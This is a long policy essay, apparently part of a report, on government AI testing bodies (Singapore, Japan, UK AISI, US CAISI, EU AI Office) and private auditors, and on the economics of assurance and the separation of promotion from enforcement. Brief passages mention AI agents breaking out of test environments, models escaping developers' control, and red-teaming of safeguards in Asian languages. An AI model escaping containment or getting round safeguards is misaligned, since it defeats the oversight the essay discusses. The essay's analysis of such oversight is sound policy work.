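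The testing ranges from AI Verify questionnaires, which are shallow, to outside specialists' tests of live applications, which can go quite deep. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has chosen problems that larger countries tend to neglect. It worked with Japan's institute on translating safety benchmarks, with Canada's on whether AI graders are consistent across languages, and with South Korea's on whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Testing across languages is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil.

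Little has been published. The most relevant report came out in February 2025, after a challenge in which people tried to break language models' safeguards in Asian languages and cultural settings. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* describes its purpose as testing whether the safeguards held up in those settings. The pilot's case studies describe methods and difficulties. Under the Sandbox's rules, a firm's failure becomes public only if the firm agrees, so the published record can't show how many firms did badly.

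There is also little good data on uptake. The ministry named ten organisations that had tested AI Verify or commented on it by the 2022 launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) named eight testers, all of them on the earlier list. IMDA may have picked the best-known names, and anyone can now download the software without telling IMDA.

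IMDA's AI programmes impose no consequences on firms, but IMDA has punished organisations in areas where it has legal powers. In January 2019 the Personal Data Protection Commission, which is part of IMDA, fined the public health group SingHealth and its IT provider a total of S$1 million after hackers stole 1.5 million patients' data. The fines are good evidence that an authority with a promotional mandate can still punish organisations. The evidence would be stronger if the two organisations had been foreign technology companies that Singapore wanted to attract.

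### For and against the Singapore model

Defenders of the model start from Singapore's size. The Future of Privacy Forum calls Singapore "a price-taker rather than a price-setter" in AI rules, meaning it has to accept what Brussels, Washington and Beijing decide. A developer that found Singapore's rules too strict could leave without losing many customers. On this view, Singapore can have more influence by making tools that firms want to use and sharing what it learns with the committees that write international standards. IMDA has mapped AI Verify onto the main international standard for managing AI, and it designed the Sandbox partly to supply material for future testing standards.

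Defenders can also argue that the binding rules come from other sources. The central bank supervises banks' use of AI, the Health Sciences Authority regulates medical software, and data protection law applies across sectors. A bank with a discriminatory loan model would answer to the central bank regardless of its AI Verify results. This leaves IMDA to help firms find problems before a regulator does. The arrangement is weakest for general-purpose AI, since a model that helps someone make a weapon doesn't belong to any one sector.

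Critics object that the behaviour of firms that volunteer for testing reveals little about firms that don't. Many Gujarat factories skipped even a compulsory audit, and AI Verify is optional. It also gives firms more control than Gujarat's old system did, since they can run their own tests, choose what goes in the report and show it to customers as a sign of trustworthiness. IMDA's disclaimers are clear, but customers who see a government-designed report may not read them.

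The lack of AI legislation is a more direct cause of this softness than IMDA's promotional mandate, since IMDA has the same mandate in data protection and telecommunications, where it can impose fines. But the government has avoided AI legislation partly because it doesn't want to stifle innovation and investment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If growth goals weakened oversight in Singapore, they probably did so when ministers decided what powers to give IMDA, before its staff began testing AI systems.

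### Japan

Japan went further and put promotion into its AI law. The AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, aims mainly to increase AI research and use, and it created an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law contains no penalties. Japanese officials still have a little more power over companies than IMDA has under AI Verify, which doesn't require firms to share their findings with anyone.

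Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, publishes guides on evaluating AI systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. It is part of an agency that promotes information technology under the economy ministry, which both promoted and oversaw nuclear power before Fukushima. The comparison is only partly fair, because the ministry's nuclear inspectors approved reactors and the AI institute has no approval role. If Japan later made the institute's evaluations a condition of selling an AI system, it would recreate the arrangement it abolished for reactors in 2012.

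## Does AI assurance raise adoption and growth?

In both Singapore and Britain, the growth case for testing is that it makes people trust AI, that they then use it more, and that the economy grows as a result. In a written statement to UK Parliament in 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, applied this argument to the private firms that test and audit AI systems. She said a world-leading assurance market would "build confidence in and drive adoption of AI". But the figures British politicians usually quote show how large AI or the assurance industry might become, and don't show that assurance leads anyone to use AI.

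### How large the assurance industry might become

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) puts the UK assurance industry at 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion. The others are mostly AI developers and general firms that also sell assurance. The study projects £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that DSIT hired, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* that it assumed the market would keep growing at roughly the rate of the last five years, even if many of the present barriers remained.

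A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) nearly tripled the projection to £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", but it gives no method. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the gross value added of the UK's whole AI sector at £11.8 billion that year. The projection would make AI assurance larger in 2035 than the entire sector was in 2024, though this isn't absurd, since the sector had doubled in twelve months.

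*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Britain's share of the global AI assurance market could be worth almost $24 billion (£18 billion) in 2030. The estimate uses a forecast by the investment firm Juniper Ventures that the global market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. It assumes that Britain wins about 8.5% of that market, the share it had of the global cybersecurity market in 2022.

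| Estimate | Amount | Target year | What it measures | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | £6.53 billion | 2035 | UK GVA | About 18% |
| Government roadmap, 2025 | £18.8 billion | 2035 | UK GVA | About 30% |
| Juniper Ventures' forecast | $276 billion | 2030 | Global revenue | About 109% |
| Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | £18 billion | 2030 | UK revenue | Not comparable |

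The two figures near £18 billion measure different things, revenue in 2030 and value added in 2035, so they don't confirm each other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mistakenly date the roadmap's 2035 figure to 2030. The figures also cover different technologies, because Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways count some that are still in their infancy or don't exist yet, including methods for aligning AI with its developers' goals.

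None of these projections supports the argument that assurance raises adoption by building trust, and the British ones assume the reverse. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it rises as people use more AI, and the roadmap's higher figure depends on firms adopting AI first. A large assurance industry in 2035 would therefore be just as likely if assurance had no effect on adoption.

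### An economy £400 billion larger

The potential growth from AI itself is much larger. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) uses an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. From this, the committee calculates that AI could add "up to" £38 billion of output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A footnote explains only that the committee used current GDP, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

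£38 billion is 1.3% of an economy of about £2.9 trillion. If output grows 1.3 points faster every year, then after ten years it is larger by

1.013¹⁰ − 1 = 13.8%

and 13.8% of £2.9 trillion is £400 billion. The committee used only the top of the OECD's range. The bottom gives 1.004¹⁰ − 1 = 4.1%, or about £120 billion. Both sums also assume that people work as many hours as before, so that the whole gain in productivity becomes extra output.

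Ministers had already converted the same OECD range differently. In November 2025, one told the Lords that it was equivalent to £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. The top of that range is about two and a half times the bottom, while the top of the OECD's is more than three times the bottom, so the conversion must have involved more than multiplying both ends by the same number.

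The consultancy BCG estimates a smaller gain of 0.3 to 0.8 points a year, which it translates into £400 billion to £1 trillion. The total looks higher than the committee's figure because BCG adds up the gains over the whole decade, while the committee measured the size of the economy at the end. On the committee's method, BCG's range would be roughly £90–240 billion.

These are all estimates of what AI is worth, and nobody seems to have estimated how much of that value depends on assurance. As an invented example, if assurance added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the economy would be about £29 billion larger after ten years. That is far more than AISI's £66 million a year. The case for funding AISI therefore doesn't require a gain near £400 billion, but it does require assurance to increase adoption.

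### Does assurance make people trust AI?

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accountancy firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought AI needed regulation. Most said they would trust a system more if it came with safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks. That is weak evidence that assurance raises adoption, because hardly anyone would say in a survey that safety checks put them off.

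Experiments give better evidence, but their results are mixed. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked about 300 people to consider AI systems with and without a label. The label raised their trust and stated willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. It could ease worries about how a system handled data, but was less effective against worries about how well it worked. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who already trusted the institution that issued the seal.

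British research has similar findings. DSIT's study included focus groups with 35 members of the public, who judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, and wanted details only for high-risk uses. According to the roadmap, the public cares as much about who does the assuring as about how they do it. Yet the government left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap and chose to start with the assurance profession, through a code of ethics and a skills framework. This may well be sensible, since the technical standards for certifying products barely exist, but customers choosing a chatbot will not see an auditor's professional qualification.

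For AISI the link is weaker still. A hospital manager wants to know whether the software will misread a scan, and a participant in DSIT's focus groups worried about getting the wrong diagnosis from a GP's system. AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities don't measure either risk. AISI can help adoption by helping to prevent accidents that would frighten everybody, though this wouldn't show buyers that a particular product works well. The committee thinks that incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments have already damaged trust. If so, preventing such accidents is the best growth argument for a security institute, though the benefit would be very hard to measure because it consists of accidents that didn't happen.

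### Do people need to trust AI to use it?

AI use has risen while trust in it has fallen. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly, a good deal more than were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries where Gillespie's team had asked similar questions before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as they used it more. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* describes British adoption as rising but uneven. Over the same period, DSIT found that neither the firms deploying AI nor the public knew much about assurance.

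People often use things they say they distrust. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker report that MIT students, including some who had said they cared about privacy, readily gave away their friends' email addresses for free pizza. An employee whose manager has bought an AI tool, or a student with an essay due, may use AI for reasons unrelated to trust.

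In surveys, businesses put other barriers to using AI ahead of trust. When the Office for National Statistics asked British firms about barriers in 2023, the most common answer was difficulty in finding a use for AI (39%), followed by cost (21%) and lack of skills (16%). In the United States, Census Bureau economists found in early 2024 that most firms without plans to use AI thought it didn't apply to their business. These surveys predate the AI agents that firms now worry about, and the answers might be different today. But in July 2026, IMF economists still linked Britain's potential gains from AI to infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and openness to trade (IMF, 2026). They didn't list assurance separately, though it could come under regulation.

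The defenders' best reply is that the number of users doesn't show how deeply they use AI. Somebody who distrusts a chatbot can still let it draft an email, which takes seconds to check, but a bank won't let a model it distrusts approve loans. BCG separates broad, off-the-shelf use from deep use built into a particular industry's work, and expects additional gains from the second. DSIT also found that demand for assurance was most developed in risk-sensitive sectors, with finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals the main customers of specialised firms. This fits the experiment in which labels mattered more when the stakes were high. Assurance may therefore do little to increase the number of people using AI, but quite a lot to widen the range of tasks they are willing to use it for.

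According to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, the committee argues that good safeguards would give more businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI. A small firm can't test a model itself, so someone else's test is more useful to it than to a bank. But small firms are also the most likely to be short of money and skills, and an assurance mark on a product doesn't provide those.

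### Models that arrive late

Safeguards can also reduce adoption if developers respond by keeping their products out of a country. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study and the source of Smith's figures for delayed or withheld releases, 7% in the UK and 11% in the EU. Its researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to work out why some came late or never. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" that regulation delays access to the latest models.

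The findings do not fit well with Smith's case against new British powers. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they found to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. The study therefore suggests that strict rules can slow access, but not whether safety testing would.

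The delays also seem to have done Britain little harm. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a well-known capabilities index. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though EU developers could use the model from the start. Meta alone held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had made the rules clearer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier. The work has had no formal peer review, and its breakdown of causes is approximate because companies seldom announce their real reasons for a delay.

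*Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, an earlier study for the government by the same consultancy, Frontier Economics, suits this question because it models both the costs of complying with possible AI rules and the effect of customer trust on AI spending. A scheme's effect on growth is the difference between the two, which could easily be positive for medical software and negative for a tool that writes advertisements.

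### What a certificate is worth

Frontier Economics names information asymmetry as one of the barriers in the assurance market. The idea comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains why buyers who can't judge quality may drive good products out of a market. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI products.

In an invented example, half the AI products on sale are good and worth £100,000 to a business, and half are bad and worth £20,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average, £60,000. If a good product costs £70,000 to make, its maker stops selling it, and only the bad ones are left. Assurance should raise adoption in this situation, because a trustworthy test would bring the good products back.

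Suppose there is a test that costs £5,000. Good products always pass, and so does a share p of the bad ones. A buyer who sees a certificate will then pay, in thousands of pounds,

(100 + 20p) ÷ (1 + p)

which is the average value of the products that hold one. The good maker needs at least 75 to cover the product and the test.

| Bad products that pass | Price with a certificate | Good maker's profit |
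|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| 10% | £92,700 | £17,700 |
| 45% | £75,200 | £200 |
| 60% | £70,000 | Loss of £5,000 |
| 100% | £60,000 | Loss of £15,000 |

Once a little over 45% of bad products pass, the certificate is worthless to the people it was meant to help. A scheme that everyone can complete, such as AI Verify, which has no pass mark, belongs in the bottom row if customers treat the finished report as a certificate.

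Buyers can't observe p, so they have to estimate it, and their best evidence is whether any product ever fails. If a tester has never published a bad result, a sensible buyer who knows that the market contains bad products will assume the test lets them through. The growth argument therefore requires the tester to report failures. AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra gives outsiders a reason to believe AISI when it finds nothing wrong. CAISI, under its growth duties, has singled out only Chinese models for criticism, so a buyer in Brazil or India has much less reason to be reassured by its silence about American ones. This makes it harder for CAISI to help sell American AI abroad, as it is meant to do.

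There is some evidence that real customers respond to assurance. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles County made restaurants put their hygiene grades in the window in 1998, customers' spending responded to the grades and inspection scores improved. They also found less food poisoning, though later researchers have disputed this. Inspectors there gave some restaurants Bs and Cs, whereas the issuer of TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, gave it out without much checking. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, since dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest.

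The British government admits in its AI assurance roadmap that the quality of what assurance firms sell is "currently unclear". It also cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

### When the rated pay the rater

A buyer can also misjudge p for years. Credit ratings are the standard example. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead.

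Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings before S&P did, which makes it possible to see how the change affected ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares bonds that both agencies had rated. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings on average. S&P started charging borrowers in 1974, and the gap disappeared because its ratings rose. They rose most where S&P could expect higher fees or where the borrower was weaker.

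Investors kept relying on ratings for another three decades. During the American housing boom, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. When investors understood this, they almost completely stopped buying such securities, including sound ones, which is Akerlof's result on a large scale.

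The comparison has limits, because borrower-paid ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better than those of mortgage securities. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds and none matters much to an agency, whereas a few banks arranged most of the mortgage deals and could take them to a competitor. Advanced AI has only a handful of developers, so it is more like the mortgage business. AISI takes no fees from developers, so the parallel is closer for the private assurance firms that ministers want to help grow. The £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion projections are largely estimates of what firms will pay to have AI systems checked, and many of those systems are their own. DSIT found that most customers currently want assurance to protect their reputations, and such customers have little use for a bad result. They can also limit what an auditor sees, and the roadmap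 lists their reluctance to share information as a barrier to good work.

The credit rating agencies also survived. American and international rules used ratings to set banks' capital requirements and pension funds' investment limits, so the agencies had customers whether or not anyone believed the ratings. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want mandatory standards partly because they would create demand for assurance, as emissions standards did for climate technology. That would probably work, but demand would no longer depend on the quality of the assurance, which would remove one of the few commercial penalties for lenient auditors.

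Timing is a harder problem for the growth argument, because a lenient tester can raise adoption for as long as customers believe it. Generous ratings helped the mortgage business grow during the more than thirty years between S&P's decision to charge borrowers and the collapse. A minister who wants good adoption figures by the next election benefits equally from customers' trust in AI whether or not it is justified.

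## Ways of separating promotion from judgement

To deal with this conflict of interest, reformers have tried to keep the growth argument for testing while taking the results, or the decisions based on them, away from people who need good adoption figures. Their designs protect different outcomes.

| Design | Protects best | Protects least | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body plus a separate regulator | Access, depth and consequences | Publication | Developers may avoid the country |
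| Testing body with a basis in law but no enforcement role | Survival | Consequences | Officials can ignore its findings |
| Deadline for publishing results | Publication | Access, where sharing is voluntary | Some developers stop sharing early |
| Enforcer inside a department that promotes AI | Access and consequences | Publication | The same leaders answer for growth and penalties |
| Private auditors | Depth, if developers let them in | Publication and consequences | Auditors depend on the companies they judge |

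### A regulator beside AISI

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted ministers' argument that trust drives adoption, and hoped Britain could export AI assurance. Ministers had used this reasoning to support voluntary testing, but the committee used it to ask for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI.

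The regulator SCL describes could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. The safeguards would apply during development as well as after launch.

A developer that wanted to launch a model the law treats as high-risk would have to produce evidence for its safety claims and give independent evaluators proper access. If the evidence showed that the model exceeded a limit, the regulator could delay the launch. The model would need a new assessment if the developer later gave it new capabilities or weakened its safeguards.

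Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. Growth would still influence the decision, since a minister could set a loose limit to please developers. But the committee wants the public to know who set each limit and on what evidence, and to be able to challenge it. AISI's staff could then report that a model had exceeded the limit without weighing the economic cost of a delay.

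Formally separating AISI from the regulator would not make developers see them as separate. A company that knew AISI's evidence could stop a launch would be more careful about what it showed AISI. In the earlier sharing example, a power to block releases backfired unless access was compulsory. The committee does ask for legal powers of access, so its design is coherent, but only if Parliament passes both parts.

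The committee also acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A regulator could keep a model off the British market but could do little about one that anybody can download. Presenting the regulator as a growth measure also carries a risk, because a later minister could blame the regulator if growth didn't arrive.

#### The government's response

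Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response was not due until January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave an informal one on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned him in Parliament. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript, in which Burnham offered four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts could work inside the companies' laboratories. Byrne said the principles echoed many of the committee's own.

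However, they left out the regulator. 10 Downing Street announced no AI safety bill and no new power to stop a model. It pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting public services.

Earlier statements suggest that ministers would resist the strongest powers. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in September the Cabinet Office rejected a last-resort shutdown power because "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and argued that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. That argument is sound for a model that criminals run abroad, but weaker against the committee's proposal, which would mostly apply to companies that want British customers. Officials were still considering narrower measures, and Narayan (2026) told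 Byrne that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### A legal basis without enforcement powers

A more modest reform would establish the testing body in law and leave enforcement to others. The draft Great American AI Act would do this for CAISI and give it five times the annual funding in H.R. 9363. FedScoop reports that CAISI would evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and write voluntary guidelines, while large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government.

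The draft also moves some promotional work to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which would look for federal laws that hold back AI innovation. But the separation would be incomplete, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would share the job of promoting American standards abroad.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings. The transportation secretary can reject its recommendations, but must answer each one within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

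AI testing bodies could copy the duty to reply fairly easily. If AISI told a minister that a safeguard was failing, the minister would have to say in writing what the government would do about it. Copying the board's access to evidence is harder. An airline can't hide a plane crash, whereas an AI evaluator wants to examine models before anything has gone wrong. A testing body with a basis in law would be safe from abolition, but without a legal right to see models it might still have none to test.

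### A deadline for publishing

A publication duty would take the decision to release a finding away from the people who have reason to delay it. For example, the law could require a testing body to publish its results within 60 days of a model's release. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, has followed a similar rule for years. It tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw and removes its reason to stall.

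The duty would have to cover every completed test, including those with unremarkable results. A rule for "significant" results would let officials leave out the middling findings that are most likely to go unreported. The duty should also cover a list of the tests that staff planned but didn't run, since no deadline applies to a test that never took place.

Security exceptions could undermine the duty. The halt to CAISI's model reports was supposed to be temporary, but it had lasted five months by November. A narrow exception would let officials remove details that would help an attacker, such as the prompts that defeated a safeguard, but not the fact that the safeguard failed. An official who wanted to withhold more would have to give written reasons to a committee of cleared legislators and renew the request every few months. Companies would need the same limits. Byrne told Burnham that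 Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Guaranteed publication could make developers less willing to share their models. If it raised the developer's loss in the earlier sharing example from £200 million to £300 million, the threshold for sharing a model would fall from 3.5% to 7 ÷ 300, or about 2.3%. The testing body can avoid most of that fall by also testing models after release and publishing those results. The developer would then face a bad report whether or not it had shared the model early, so it would gain much less by refusing. But in tests after release, evaluators would have only the public version, with its safeguards on.

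A deadline also needs a penalty. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results* (2020) that sponsors had reported only 41% of the due trials on time, and that the regulator had not fined anyone. A testing body probably can't fine itself, so the penalty would have to be a court order or an embarrassing hearing.

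Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead require developers to test their models and publish the findings, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Customers would learn more than they do now, but the information would come from the company selling the product.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission put promotion and enforcement in the same body, the AI Office, which it set up in 2024 inside its digital policy department, DG CONNECT. Some of the Office's staff enforce the EU's AI Act, while others support AI research, start-ups and the use of AI in industry and public services.

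Since August 2026 the Office has had powers over general-purpose models that AISI and CAISI lack. It can demand documents, evaluate models or hire independent experts to do so, and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

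The AI Act also partly guards against the Office's mixed loyalties by letting a panel of independent scientists send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but its staff would find it harder to overlook a problem that outside experts had put in writing. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outside groups for the same purpose, though unlike the groups they proposed, the panel can't take a developer to court.

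The Office's clearest achievement is the code of practice it published in July 2025, a year before it could fine developers. Independent experts drafted the code, which shows developers how to meet the Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and safety. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Developers knew that fines would follow, so the code is a fair example of persuasion working because it was backed by the threat of fines.

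The penalties are too new to judge. By December 2026 the Office had held its powers for only four months, and a contested case takes far longer. DG CONNECT's handling of the social network X under a different law gives some idea. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later. So a department that promotes technology can punish a large American company, although Europe was not relying on X for growth. A penalty against Mistral, the French developer that European politicians like to celebrate, would be much better evidence. The fine against X also angered the American government, which within weeks barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and an architect of that law, from entering the United States.

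### Private auditors

In the United States the main alternative is to leave the judging to private firms. When President Trump met the heads of AI companies on 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't oblige a company to act on what the auditor finds.

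A private auditor doesn't have to please a minister, but it may have other conflicts of interest. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a deal with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. It therefore has both a promotional and an evaluation role, the combination that worries critics of CAISI, and it earns money from at least the promotional one. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

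Evaluators that take no fees have milder conflicts. METR, the nonprofit that AISI chose for its outside review, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. METR has adopted a conflict of interest policy, but there may be no qualified evaluators without ties to the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with them.

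Developers also control how long evaluators can test a model. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release but got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often considered necessary. SecureBio cut back its assessment, and the public knows this only because evaluators who follow the standard are asked to disclose such conditions. Accenture's arrangement could give its staff much more time. If so, private auditors might see more of a model than AISI does but have less freedom to describe it.

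Anthropic's draft bill would make private auditing a legal duty. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies regularly, and that the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an auditor could still lose future work over a harsh report. If an auditor earns £2 million a year from a client and expects four more years of work, a report that carries a 30% chance of losing the client would cost it £2.4 million on average, more than this year's fee. A registration office could remove that risk by assigning and paying auditors itself, as in the Gujarat trial.

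Under the draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model. This would apply to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, so only Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth, could start a case, although a judge would decide it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

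Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use both kinds of tester. Under her October framework, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check before release that developers had met federal standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give both groups access. With two sets of testers, someone is more likely to expose a softened finding, but they cost more and would compete for the same few specialists.

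### The case against separation

Opponents of separation can point out that AISI gained from being close to ministers, since within a day of receiving its warning letter, Burnham was reading parts of it to MPs. An independent agency would have had to publish the letter and hope he noticed. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who already advised the prime minister, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

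Access can depend on ministers too. Britain's AI minister had lobbied for the White House's October reversal over AISI's access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The head of an independent agency would have had much less to offer the White House. A legal right of access in Britain would not have helped either, because American officials were blocking access.

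Moving a testing body also takes time and loses staff. Burnham abolished AISI's old department in July, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that ministers admitted parts of it still had nowhere to go. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity (Raconteur, *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI's staff would be among the most likely to leave because they could earn much more at a developer.

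But being close to ministers has a drawback. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* notes that the Cabinet Office took on AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services along with AISI. The institute moved from a department that promoted AI to an office that must get civil servants to use it. Burnham wanted to hear AISI's warning, but a successor whose reputation depended on AI in hospitals might not, and would control AISI's budget and leadership just as closely.

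The committee's proposal avoids some of these drawbacks because it wouldn't require AISI to move. Ministers could keep their advisers close while the new regulator dealt with developers at a distance. Staffing would be the hardest part, because the regulator would need people who could judge developers' evidence, and many of the British officials with that skill already work for AISI. Hiring them would weaken AISI's testing, but relying on AISI's advice instead would make the regulator's decisions only as independent as AISI, which answers to the prime minister.
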